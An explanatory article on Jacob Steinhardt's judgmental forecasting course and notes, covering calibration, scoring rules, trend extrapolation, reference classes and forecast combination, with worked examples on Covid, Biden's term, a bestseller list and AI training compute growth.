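# Jacob Steinhardt's Bounded Regret forecasting notes and their use on AI progress

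## The Berkeley course and how it defines a good forecast

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by weighing the available evidence, usually because there are too few comparable cases to rely on a statistical model alone. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, began teaching a class on it in January 2022. He had posted draft lecture notes on his blog, Bounded Regret, in late 2021. Three of those posts cover the core of the method, almost entirely through worked examples: a homework assignment that runs late, Joe Biden's chances of finishing a term, and a memoir's place on a bestseller list. Steinhardt has also used these methods to forecast the test scores of AI systems.

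### The class and its notes

The class started as Stat 157/260. UC Berkeley's guide for 2024–25 lists Forecasting as Stat 165, a three-unit course, and Stat 157 as a seminar on varying topics. The class was using the new number by spring 2024, when Steinhardt gave the lecture *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2024) and students could propose questions for the class competition.

The course is built around that competition. According to *Course Overview*, the opening chapter of the course's online book, each week's homework includes several forecasting questions, the results go on a public leaderboard, and the instructors compete too. Friday classes are for discussion. The staff believed the course was the first of its kind. Three years later, the format had changed little. *Inner Game of Forecasting*, a Friday worksheet from February 2025, still put students in groups of two or three, this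 time to place statements on a "likelihood thermometer" according to how likely each one felt. The latest public class materials date from that spring, and it is unclear whether Berkeley taught the course in 2026.

The three posts are slightly older than the class, which matters because they describe several trends as they stood at the time of writing. LessWrong, a discussion forum, carried copies, and the archive of its mirror site GreaterWrong (2021) lists the first, "Forecasting: Zeroth and First Order", under 18 November 2021. It lists the second, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), under 24 November, though a note in the text gives 3 November as the day of writing. The main example in the third, *Combining Forecasts*, concerns book sales in the week of 21 November, and a list of links under another forum post, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, includes a comment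 on it from 10 December, so it was posted between those dates.

The course staff later revised the posts into an online book of eighteen chapters. The book's version of the first post, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, uses social protection's share of US government spending instead of carbon emissions as an example of a stable quantity, and British Covid data instead of worldwide data. It also adds "as of early 2022" to Steinhardt's guesses about how long certain trends would last, and a footnote refers to the lecture as last year's. The book is unfinished, and the chapter by Denain and Steinhardt, *Independence Assumptions*, contains only the words "Notes tbd".

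### Ten cases or fewer

A table in *Course Overview* states the premise of the course, that statistical modeling is for questions with thirty or more data points and forecasting is for questions with ten or fewer. The staff offer these numbers as a loose analogy, but estimates do become less precise with fewer cases. If an event happened in about half of thirty comparable cases, the standard error on that rate is roughly 9 percentage points; with ten cases it is 16. The ten cases are also rarely comparable in every way that matters, so someone has to judge, without a formula, how closely each one resembles the case at hand.

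So the course aims to train students' judgment instead of replacing it. *The Inner Game of Forecasting*, another chapter of the book, compares this to learning a forehand in tennis, which players learn from hitting balls rather than from a coach's instructions. It warns that students who treat the named techniques as mathematical recipes may miss something much more important about the question.

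A forecast in the course has three steps. *Course Overview* illustrates them with a question from the first week of class, posed on 17 January 2022: how many confirmed Covid cases will the authorities report for 24 January?

1. Form a worldview, meaning a rough picture of what drives the answer. For Covid this takes some reading about how epidemics spread and about herd immunity. It also means knowing that people become more careful when case numbers rise, and that tests pass through a supply chain with delays and limited capacity.
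2. List considerations: the current count, how fast it is rising or falling, and any reason why confirmed cases might drift away from actual infections.
3. Combine the considerations into probabilities for each possible outcome. This takes some statistics and, as the staff admit, a lot of intuition.

The chapter never gives the resulting number, so nobody can score this forecast. The staff say that once people have had some practice with probabilities, the big misses come from overlooking a consideration that changes the answer. The staff's example is a reporting backlog that seems to have distorted San Francisco's case counts early that January, so even a forecaster who extended the curve perfectly would have missed. Much of the course therefore covers the second step, including ways of finding trends and base rates.

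### Calibration

In *Why Care About Forecasting?*, Hernandez and Ding define forecasting as estimating the probability of a well-defined outcome by some date. In one example, they have spent two hours on the chapter itself and written a first draft, and they estimate an 80% chance of finishing it in under six hours total.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. Forecasters are instead tested over many forecasts for calibration, which means that their 90% events happen nine times in ten and their 50% events happen half the time. For quantities, the equivalent is the 80% interval, a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. A student whose 80% intervals always contain the true value is making them too wide.

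Students practiced this in the first week, using the worksheet for 21 January 2022, *Calibration Group Exercises* (2022). Without the internet, they gave 80% intervals for known quantities: the weight of the Great Pyramid's stone blocks, the share of federal defendants who go to trial, and the number of cases of spontaneous human combustion in medical journals between 1600 and 1900. These questions are useful because hardly anyone knows the answers, so students have to notice how unsure they are. But an hour of practice gives only rough feedback. A badly overconfident student whose "80%" intervals contain the truth 60% of the time still has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight out of ten questions right and appearing well calibrated. Hernandez and Ding mention dozens of questions, which is closer to what the exercise needs.

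### The Brier score

If half the events in a set of questions happen, someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless. The course therefore needs a score that also rewards knowledge, and the obvious candidates fail in instructive ways.

Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, begin with a bet at even odds, with one point won or lost. A person who knows an event has a 60% chance and a person who is sure of it place the same bet, so they get the same score. Next, Zhang and Ding let people state a probability and award points equal to the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A person who believes 60% then does best by claiming 100%, which earns 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for reporting 60%.

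The Brier score fixes this by squaring the error. The version in Steinhardt's *Combining Forecasts* slides (2025) is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Take a forecaster who believes 80%, and see what each possible report would cost:

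| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting their true belief, whatever that belief is. If the true belief is p and the report is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster's choice of q affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The second term is smaller for forecasters who know more. It is 0.25 for someone who says 50% to everything, 0.16 for a calibrated 80%, and close to zero for someone who can truthfully say 99%.

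Zhang and Ding call any rule with this property strictly proper, and there are infinitely many. The other common one is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It penalizes people much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then occurs. When Zhang and Ding wrote, Metaculus, a platform that collects and combines people's forecasts, used an adjusted version of this rule.

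### The zeroth-order forecast

The course introduces its simplest technique with a student estimating how long an assignment will take. The student adds up estimates for each problem, including two hours for the hard one, and gets 7 hours, but the last three assignments took between 12 and 16 hours.

Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. Steinhardt's remedy is to stop thinking about the problems and average the times from the last three to five similar occasions, which here gives about 14 hours, double the plan. He calls this a zeroth-order forecast. It assumes that the quantity will stay near its recent average, just as a zeroth-order approximation in mathematics replaces a curve with a constant. Another student in the same post expects a six-minute bike ride, leaves at 9:04 for a 9:10 class, and arrives at 9:20 as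 usual. The trip takes 16 minutes, nearly three times the estimate. In slides also titled *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Steinhardt (2025) suggests multiplying one's plans by two or three as a rule of thumb, but still rates the average of past cases as the better guide.

The student can still use what they know about the assignment, as long as they adjust from 14 hours and not from 7. A commenter under the original post described an assignment clearly harder than any of the last three, though not as hard as two of them together, and suggested a guess of perhaps 22 hours, which seems right.

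In Steinhardt's main example outside planning, students forecast the number of deportations in 2018, under the Trump administration. They get the yearly figures from 2001 to 2016, ending with 332,227, and might expect a jump because the president had changed. The actual number was 337,287, so repeating the 2016 figure would have given a forecast 1.5% too low.

The example makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Steinhardt recommends averaging recent cases, and the average of the last five years in the table is about 382,000, which misses by 13%. Deportations also varied more than the result suggests, falling by a fifth between 2014 and 2015 alone. The same shortcut of taking the figure from two years before would typically have missed by about 14% in earlier years, and it would not have come as close as 1.5% in any of the fourteen years that can be checked from the table.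 "No big change" was a good central guess for 2018, but the precision was luck. An 80% interval based on those past misses would have run from roughly 270,000 to 430,000.

Steinhardt's counterexample is border apprehensions, the number of people whom agents catch crossing. They come from the same field of policy and are a similar kind of number, but they have changed quickly in the past, and a constant forecast would have done worse. He proposes checking how much direct power the executive has over a government statistic, and how much it has varied in the past, before trusting a constant forecast for it. He admits he has no good answer on the first, so in practice the decision depends on the statistic's history.

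### Does the training help?

Grilo (2024) shared the book on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in a post titled *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes*. A reader, JamesN, asked what evidence guides this approach and how much more accurate students should expect to become. Grilo tagged Steinhardt, but no reply from Steinhardt appears in the thread.

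The book contains a partial answer. Hernandez and Ding cite Douglas Hubbard's finding that most people can become calibrated in about two hours, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that about an hour of training improved people's forecasts by 14% against a control group. Tetlock's result comes from the Good Judgment Project, which he ran with Barbara Mellers. Kokotajlo (2019) reviews the project's record in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The project randomly assigned some of them to this training, which covered probability, base rates and common biases.

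Trained volunteers did better than the control group in all four years. The project's own figures are a little lower than the one in the course book: the trained group's Brier scores were about 10% better in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. For a calibrated forecaster, a 10% improvement is roughly the difference between being right 80% and 83% of the time. That is a modest gain, but it took only an hour of reading.

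The project asked trained volunteers to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo notes that only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy, which favors the zeroth-order forecast in particular. Because the volunteers chose their own tags, the correlation may partly reflect which questions lend themselves to comparison.

Critics have since challenged the main result. Volunteers in the tournament could choose which questions to answer and when, so they could score well without forecasting well by picking easy questions or waiting until the news had nearly settled the answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), Hauenstein and colleagues reanalyzed the first two years with a statistical model that separates ability from these choices. The benefits of training and teamwork shrank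 or disappeared, and in some cases reversed. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing well is part of the skill. She has proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. No results seem to be public.

That defense is weaker for the Berkeley course than for the tournament, because students answer assigned questions. If training mostly taught the volunteers which questions to answer and when, little of the gain would carry over to a class.

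Nobody has published a controlled test of the course itself. The leaderboard isn't a substitute, because it ranks students against each other with no untrained group for comparison. A semester of scored weekly forecasts offers far more feedback than a one-hour module, so the effect could well be larger. But the tournament's evidence on practice is mixed. Volunteers who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, while those who repeatedly revised their forecast on the same question tended to do better.

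## Trend lines and base rates: Covid, computing power and Biden's term

A forecast that repeats the recent average goes badly wrong when something is growing fast. Steinhardt's example is Covid in February 2020. Most people would have agreed that case numbers were going to rise, but they still expected the end of March to look much like the middle of February.

His alternative is the first-order forecast, which draws a line through the recent data and extends it. The result depends on which data the forecaster picks. The number of free intensive-care beds was hardly changing in late February, so extending its trend would have led to a forecast of no shortage. Case numbers were rising, and because some patients need intensive care a week or two after infection, extending that trend implied that the beds would fill.

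Steinhardt leaves students to discuss which variables to fit a trend line to. In the Covid example, it seems better to choose the variable that drives the others, especially if there is a known reason for it to keep growing. Infections can keep growing because infected people infect others, whereas empty hospital beds this week don't help keep beds empty next month.

### Straight lines on two scales

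A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that cases multiply by the same factor every day, whereas on an ordinary scale it means they rise by the same number. If ln N = a + bt, where N is the number of cases on day t, then N = eᵃ × eᵇᵗ, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / b. In early 2020, Covid cases were doubling about every 4.5 days, or rising by 17% a day. Suppose a country has 100 cases one day and 117 the next. Adding 17 a day gives 610 cases after thirty days, while doubling every 4.5 days gives about 10,000.

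The revised chapter, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, applies this to British data. An ordinary straight line through 15–25 February adds about 0.002 cases per million people per day, or one case a week in a population of 67 million. By mid-March Britain was confirming hundreds of cases a day. The logarithmic line did far better, but only from the end of February onward. Cases had been flat until 23 February, so a forecaster on the 25th had only two days of growth to use. It is easy in hindsight to pick the stretch of data where the exponential fits, but at the time, knowledge of how epidemics spread was the better argument for an exponential.

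### Saturation

Exponential forecasts also fail if they run for too long. About 25 doublings would have taken Covid from a few hundred cases to everyone on Earth in under four months. Steinhardt uses the term "saturation effects" for the forces that prevent this, and suggests looking for hard limits to get a rough bound on when they must begin. Tesla's revenue, for example, grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035.

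A common model of saturation is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − m)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln 2 / k leaves that expression unchanged, so early data contain almost no information about where the curve will flatten, and the forecaster has to get the ceiling from another source.

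Accuracy on a test can't exceed 100%, but revenue and computing power have no fixed ceiling. They are limited by money, factories and chips, and the supply of those grows too. In many such cases, Steinhardt expects growth to continue at a slower pace rather than level off. He also thinks most people underestimate how long trends last.

### Ten times a year, for four more years

In the 2021 post, Steinhardt put numbers on that belief. He wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI experiments had grown about 10x a year since 2012. Another six or seven years at that rate would use up the world's entire then-current hardware budget, and he guessed that the trend would last four more years. He guessed that Tesla's 50% growth would last five years, but it ended early. Revenue rose only 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Tesla posts record revenue but profit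 falls short* (2025), and fell 0.2% over the following year, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026).

The computing forecast failed sooner. In the revised chapter, Steinhardt limits the 10x trend to 2012–2018. In a footnote, he compares the models that held the record for training computation at the time of two successive lectures. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, took 1.35 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Google's PaLM took 2.53 × 10²⁴. He reads this as growth of about 2x a year.

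PaLM came out in April 2022. Extending several growth rates from there for four years gives very different records:

| Growth per year | Projected largest training run, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10x (the 2021 post) | 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations |
| 4x (Epoch AI's average for 2010–2022) | 6.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2x (the revised chapter's footnote) | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks these figures, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, and it still held the record in summer 2026. Compared with this figure, the 10x projection is 50 times too high and the 2x projection is 12 times too low.

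Companies rarely publish these numbers, so a larger run may exist, but one of 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations is unlikely. The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of its theoretical speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, it would need about 16 months for a run that size.

The 2x figure was unreliable from the start because it came from two data points. Megatron-Turing and PaLM were released less than six months apart, and with their release dates the same two compute figures give growth of 3.7x a year. Epoch AI now estimates that Megatron-Turing used only 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would raise the rate to about 9x. But its table also lists an earlier Google model, FLAN 137B, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was the model that used the most training compute in 2021, the rate drops to about 1.5x.

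The 10x figure, by contrast, was out of date by 2021. On the same estimates, the largest run grew about 11x a year from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to Google's translation system of 2016. Over the next five years, the record grew only about 3x a year, and a first-order forecast is supposed to extend the recent rate. Steinhardt didn't have these estimates when he wrote the post, though.

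The best of the three projections uses the longest history. In 2022 Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train notable models had grown about 4x a year since 2010, and extending that trend from PaLM comes within a third of Grok 4's figure. The closeness is partly luck, because when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the projection for that date was less than half of Grok 4's figure. That error, roughly a factor of two, is still small compared with the other two projections' errors, which were factors of 12 and 50.

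Growth slowed for the kind of reasons Steinhardt describes. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You calculates that making models a hundred times larger every two years would take ten times more capacity each year, which he calls unrealistic. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it also needed them for experiments and serving users. Companies had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve their models, mainly by training them to reason after the initial training on text. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power for that initial training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

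Even so, the long trend hasn't flattened. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. At that rate the record would have passed 10²⁷ around the end of 2025, but You doesn't expect an initial training run of that size until 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a public forecasting question on whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ before June 2027. The length of training runs may also soon limit growth. Epoch AI finds that runs have become about 1.4x longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027 if the trend continues, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense.

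The choice of variable matters here, as it did with hospital beds. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). That is a fifth of Grok 4's total. Yet Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. A forecast of AI capabilities based on the size of the largest training run would have missed this acceleration.

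### When a trend and a constant disagree

In February 2020, the upward trend in Covid cases conflicted with the assumption that the number of lockdowns would stay the same, and the trend gave the correct forecast. Tesla's growth conflicted with the assumption that the US economy would keep roughly its present shape, but in that case Steinhardt trusted the assumption more. He asks students for rules for settling such conflicts and gives none himself.

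It helps to check how easily the constant could change. Lockdowns were rare because governments hadn't yet seen a reason for them, and a government can impose one overnight. A carmaker can't take over half of an economy without displacing thousands of other businesses. Computing power falls somewhere between these cases, because companies can build data centers but need years to do it.

### Will Biden still be president?

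Some questions have no series of past values to extend. On 3 November 2021, Steinhardt asked how likely it was that Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. He used base rates, meaning how often the outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases. Forecasters call such a set a reference class.

Of 58 presidential terms, 49 (84%) had lasted the full four years. But Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the nine unfinished terms had ended sooner than that. Excluding those five leaves 49 of 53, or 92%. Biden was also 78. In actuarial tables, someone that age has a 5.1% chance of dying within a year, and so about an 85% chance of surviving three years.

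Four of the 53 terms ended early: Zachary Taylor and Warren Harding died of illness, an assassin killed John F. Kennedy, and Richard Nixon resigned. All four were much younger than Biden, so 92% is probably too high. The actuarial figure accounts for age but not for assassination or resignation.

Steinhardt estimated each cause of departure separately and added them up. Nixon's is the only resignation in 58 terms, so he put resignation at 2%, including a small allowance for a coup or invasion. Four presidents had been assassinated, or 7% of terms, but only Kennedy was killed after day 288 of his term, which gives 1.7%. Steinhardt chose 3.5% as a compromise. For natural death he cut the 15% to 9%, because rich people live longer. In the revised notes he checked that adjustment against mortality rates by income and settled on 10.5%.

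| Cause of departure | 2021 post | Revised notes | 2024 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 9% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Assassination | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Resignation, impeachment, coup | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 14.5% | 16% | 30.5% |
| Still president | 85.5% | 84% | 69.5% |

Steinhardt admits that this involves many arbitrary choices. With his own alternatives, 1.7% or 7% for assassination and 9% or 15% for natural death, the answer could range from 76% to 87%. At the time, traders on the betting site PredictIt gave Biden a 22% chance of resigning, a figure he found confusing.

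The biggest change in the table looks like a mistake. In the 2024 slides, Steinhardt describes the 15% as a yearly death rate, reduces it to 9% as before, and then scales it up to 34 months, which gives 25%. But the 15% already covered three years, so he counts the time twice. Treating a three-year rate as a yearly one added 16 percentage points to the forecast, a bigger change than any of the judgment calls made.

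Biden withdrew from the election but was still president on 1 November 2024. This outcome is very weak evidence about which forecast was best. It was only 1.08 times as likely under the 92% forecast as under the 85.5% one, so someone who considered the two equally credible beforehand should now favor the higher by 52 to 48. Even the mistaken 69.5% forecast made the outcome more likely than not. Telling a true 92% from a true 85% takes about a hundred comparable cases, or four centuries of presidential terms.

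### Events that have never happened

Even if no president had ever resigned, a resignation would still be possible, so the base rate of zero would be too low an estimate. Steinhardt's rule of thumb is that an event that has not happened in n opportunities has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening at the next one. By this rule, someone who was late to their first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third.

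The rule follows from assuming that the event has some fixed but unknown chance r at each opportunity, and that before any evidence every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. The probability of n misses in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, so after seeing them the plausibility of each r is proportional to (1 − r)ⁿ. Scaling this so that the total is 1 gives (n + 1)(1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of the event next time is the average value of r:

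∫₀¹ r (n + 1)(1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 2)

This is a special case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s occurrences in n trials. For Biden, 49 completed terms out of 53 would become 50/55, or 91%.

With no observations, the rule gives George Washington a 50% chance of resigning. Steinhardt thinks that is too high and would have guessed 25%. A prior proportional to (1 − r)^(b − 1) has a mean of 1/(b + 1), so setting b = 1/p − 1 makes the starting estimate p instead of 50%. Each miss multiplies the prior by another (1 − r), which raises b by 1, so after n misses the mean is 1/(b + n + 1), or 1/(n + 1/p). With p = 0.25, the chance is 25% for Washington and 20% for John Adams. After 45 presidents without a resignation, it is 1/49, or 2.0%, close to the 1/47 from the simpler rule.

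The formula depends on how firmly the forecaster holds the starting guess, as well as on the guess itself. This family of priors gives a guess of 25% only about as much weight as four observations. A forecaster who gave it as much weight as twenty earlier presidents would still be at 5/65, or nearly 8%, after the 45.

Deciding what counts as an opportunity can be harder. Steinhardt asks how far back to count for a war between France and the United States, and whether to include the Quasi-War, their undeclared naval conflict of 1798–1800. The length of each opportunity also matters. Suppose something hasn't happened in ten years. The rule puts the chance of it happening in the next decade at about 33% if the past decade counts as one opportunity, and at 48% if each year counts separately. The rule also assumes that the chance never changes, which is doubtful for some of Steinhardt's other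 examples, such as a cure for diabetes, since researchers are working to make one more likely.

### Choosing a class to suit the answer

People can choose a reference class that leads to the conclusion they started with. Steinhardt's example is an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author put Trump in a class of candidates who get plenty of media coverage but, "let's be real, could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%. The author raised it to 3% because Trump was polling well.

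The reference class is defined using the outcome it is supposed to predict. Even without that flaw, a record with no wins doesn't justify a probability as low as 3%. Before any adjustment for good polls, the 1/(n + 2) rule gives 3% only after about 31 earlier candidates of the same kind have all lost.

Steinhardt offers two remedies. One is to use the simplest reference class available and adjust only for factors that are objective and obviously important, like Biden's age. The other is to average over many possible reference classes, so that no single choice decides the result.

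Simple reference classes can still mislead. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), an essay by a superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record), gives the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who saw Muammar Gaddafi die after giving up his weapons program, but Kim is its only member. The essay argues that people choose a class using some model of what matters, so a demographer and a political scientist will start from different classes. It recommends consulting several.

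In a reply under the essay, Steinhardt argues that a good model often matters more than the reference class. In a forecasting tournament, some superforecasters estimated future asset prices from historical movements. Steinhardt used the probabilities implied by options prices and scored far better on those questions.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* applies multicalibration, a more formal approach from computer science, to this problem. Multicalibration requires a model's predictions to match the observed frequencies in many reference classes at once, so nobody has to pick the right one. But each class needs enough cases to give a reliable frequency, and 58 presidential terms are too few to divide by age, health and party.

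## Combining forecasts: a bestseller list and a classroom

When every available reference class is small or a poor match, Steinhardt averages several of them, which he calls ensembling. In the example in his third blog post, the course staff forecast at the start of the week of 21 November 2021 whether *Will*, a memoir by the actor Will Smith, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books that week. The book had come out on 9 November, according to Penguin Random House (2021). It entered the list at number 7 and then rose to number 1.

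Steinhardt copied out the previous six weeks of the bestseller list by hand. He counted how often books with a similar history were in the top 3 a week later, and rated his trust in each reference class out of 10.

| Reference class | In the top 3 a week later | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 5 of 15 | 6 |
| Number 1 | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| Top 3, and top 8 the week before | 1 of 4 | 3.5 |
| Number 1, and top 8 the week before | 1 of 2 | 2 |

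The last class describes *Will* best but contains only two books. Weighting each fraction by its score gives (6 × 5/15 + 4 × 1/5 + 3.5 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2) / 15.5 = 0.30. (The post's text lists slightly different scores, which give 0.31.)

Steinhardt thought this was too low, because a third of top 3 books had stayed in the top 3, and a number 1 book should be more likely to stay than a typical top 3 book.

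### Two kinds of error

Steinhardt's fuller method treats each fraction as a noisy measurement of the chance for *Will*, with two sources of error. One is that the books in each class differ from *Will*, so even unlimited data on top 3 books wouldn't give the exact chance for this one. He guessed that the top 3 rate was about 0.1 too low for *Will*, with a standard deviation of 0.1. He assumed no bias in the other classes and gave them standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.07.

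The other source is sampling error. If a fraction p of N books stayed, the variance of p is roughly p(1 − p)/(N − 1). For the top 3 class, this is (1/3 × 2/3)/14 = 0.016. Adding 0.1² for imperfect similarity gives 0.026, and the weight is the inverse of this total.

| Reference class | Rate after correcting for bias | Variance from dissimilarity | Sampling variance | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
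| Top 3 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 51% |
| Number 1 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 26% |
| Top 3, then top 8 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 18% |
| Number 1, then top 8 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 5% |

The weighted average is 0.34. The whole increase comes from the guessed bias, because without it the same weights give 0.29. The data don't support that guess. Number 1 books stayed once in five cases, so books at numbers 2 and 3 stayed four times in ten. Five books are far too few to show that being number 1 is a disadvantage, but the example shows how little we could learn from the list. Even if all of Steinhardt's assumptions hold, the standard error on the 0.34 is about 0.11.

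The method also assumes that the classes are independent, but they aren't, because every number 1 book is also a top 3 book. Steinhardt therefore gave the number 1 class less weight and moved his estimate to 0.36. Halving the weight of that class gives this result.

Another member of the course staff noticed that autobiographies tend to stay near the top for a while, and that readers especially liked this one. This person gave a probability well above 50% and was right. One correct forecast is weak evidence for the reasoning, but a later audiobook chart also fits it. In the Associated Press' *The top 10 audiobooks on Audible.com* (2021), *Will* was still the top nonfiction audiobook for the week ending 3 December, and Matthew McConaughey's memoir *Greenlights*, from the previous year, was sixth.

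All four of Steinhardt's classes ignored genre, so no choice of weights could have accounted for it. The same problem affects an exercise in *Lecture 9* (2022), where Steinhardt estimated how often national leaders die in office. His ten classes were the records of five countries, each over its full history and since 1970. Intuitive weights gave 0.8% a year, and the fuller method gave 0.64%, or 2.5% over a four-year term. Steinhardt's own estimate for Biden was much higher, at 10.5% over three years for natural death alone, because he started from Biden's age, which none of the ten classes took into account.

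### Why inverse variance, and when not

Suppose several estimates are each right on average and their errors are independent, with standard deviations σᵢ. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is the sum of wᵢ²σᵢ². Moving a little weight from estimate i to estimate j changes the variance at a rate of 2wⱼσⱼ² − 2wᵢσᵢ². At the minimum this rate is zero for every pair, so wᵢσᵢ² is the same for every estimate and each weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ².

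For example, if the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the best weights are 80% and 20%, and the weighted average has a variance of 0.8. The better estimate alone has a variance of 1. Equal weights give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the second estimate.

Real sources often share their errors. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a chapter of the course book, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan give the example of forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decision of 1 February 2023. Their sources were a Citigroup economist, futures prices that implied a 94.3% chance of a quarter-point rise, and a Forbes writer's summary of what markets expected. The last two largely reflect the same opinion, so counting them separately gives the market too much weight.

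For two estimates whose errors have correlation ρ, the best weights are in the ratio (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) to (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂). In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the second estimate's weight from 20% to zero, and a higher correlation makes it negative. When two estimates share an error and the worse one exaggerates it, the gap between them shows the direction of the error, so the best correction is to move away from the worse estimate.

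In practice Steinhardt leans towards weights of 1/σ, which favor the precise estimates less strongly than 1/σ² does. His reason is that errors are usually dependent, though he says he isn't confident about this and that dependence can make it better to favor the precise estimates more strongly. This is true of the two-estimate example at a correlation of 0.5, where weights of 1/σ give a variance of 1.33, compared with 1.12 for 1/σ² and 1 for the better estimate alone.

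A better argument for his habit is that forecasters have to guess the σ's. Economists have the same difficulty even with long records of past errors. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that weights estimated from those records can be further from the true optimum than equal weights are. The puzzle is that simple averages keep beating more sophisticated methods. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues review five decades of research in *Forecast combinations* (2022) and still call simple averages hard to beat.

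In a class exercise from his 2025 slides, Steinhardt lists ten guesses at the atomic number of cadmium, which is 48, along with the width of each person's 80% interval. Equal weights give 62.5, 1/σ gives 59.6 and 1/σ² gives 55.2. The more aggressive weights come closer because of one person, who guessed 40 with the narrowest interval, only 10 wide, and so gets 40% of the weight under 1/σ². Without that guess, all three methods give about 65. If the interval was centered on 40, it ended at 45 and missed the answer, so this person was overconfident. Giving them more weight still improved the result because everyone else had guessed too high.

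### Averaging people

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts from different people. If a colleague called Frances has a somewhat better record than his, Steinhardt suggests weighting her forecast 3 to 1 over his own. By the inverse-variance rule, that weighting would be right if his typical error were about 1.7 times hers.

Without track records, the usual choices are the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest. These can differ a lot. In the 2025 slides, eleven guesses at how many sheets of paper a tree produces range from 2,500 to 200,000. The median is 10,000, but the mean is about 39,000, higher than eight of the eleven guesses. Dropping the highest and lowest guesses lowers the mean to about 25,000.

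The mean of several probability forecasts always gets a Brier score at least as good as the forecasters' average score. Suppose two people say 60% and 90%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their mean forecast of 75% scores 0.0625 (lower is better). If the event doesn't happen, their scores are 0.36 and 0.81, which average 0.585, while the mean forecast scores 0.5625. The improvement is 0.0225 either way, which is the square of half the gap between the two forecasts, so it grows as the forecasters disagree more. The mean doesn't beat every individual, though. If the event happens, the person who said 90% still does best.

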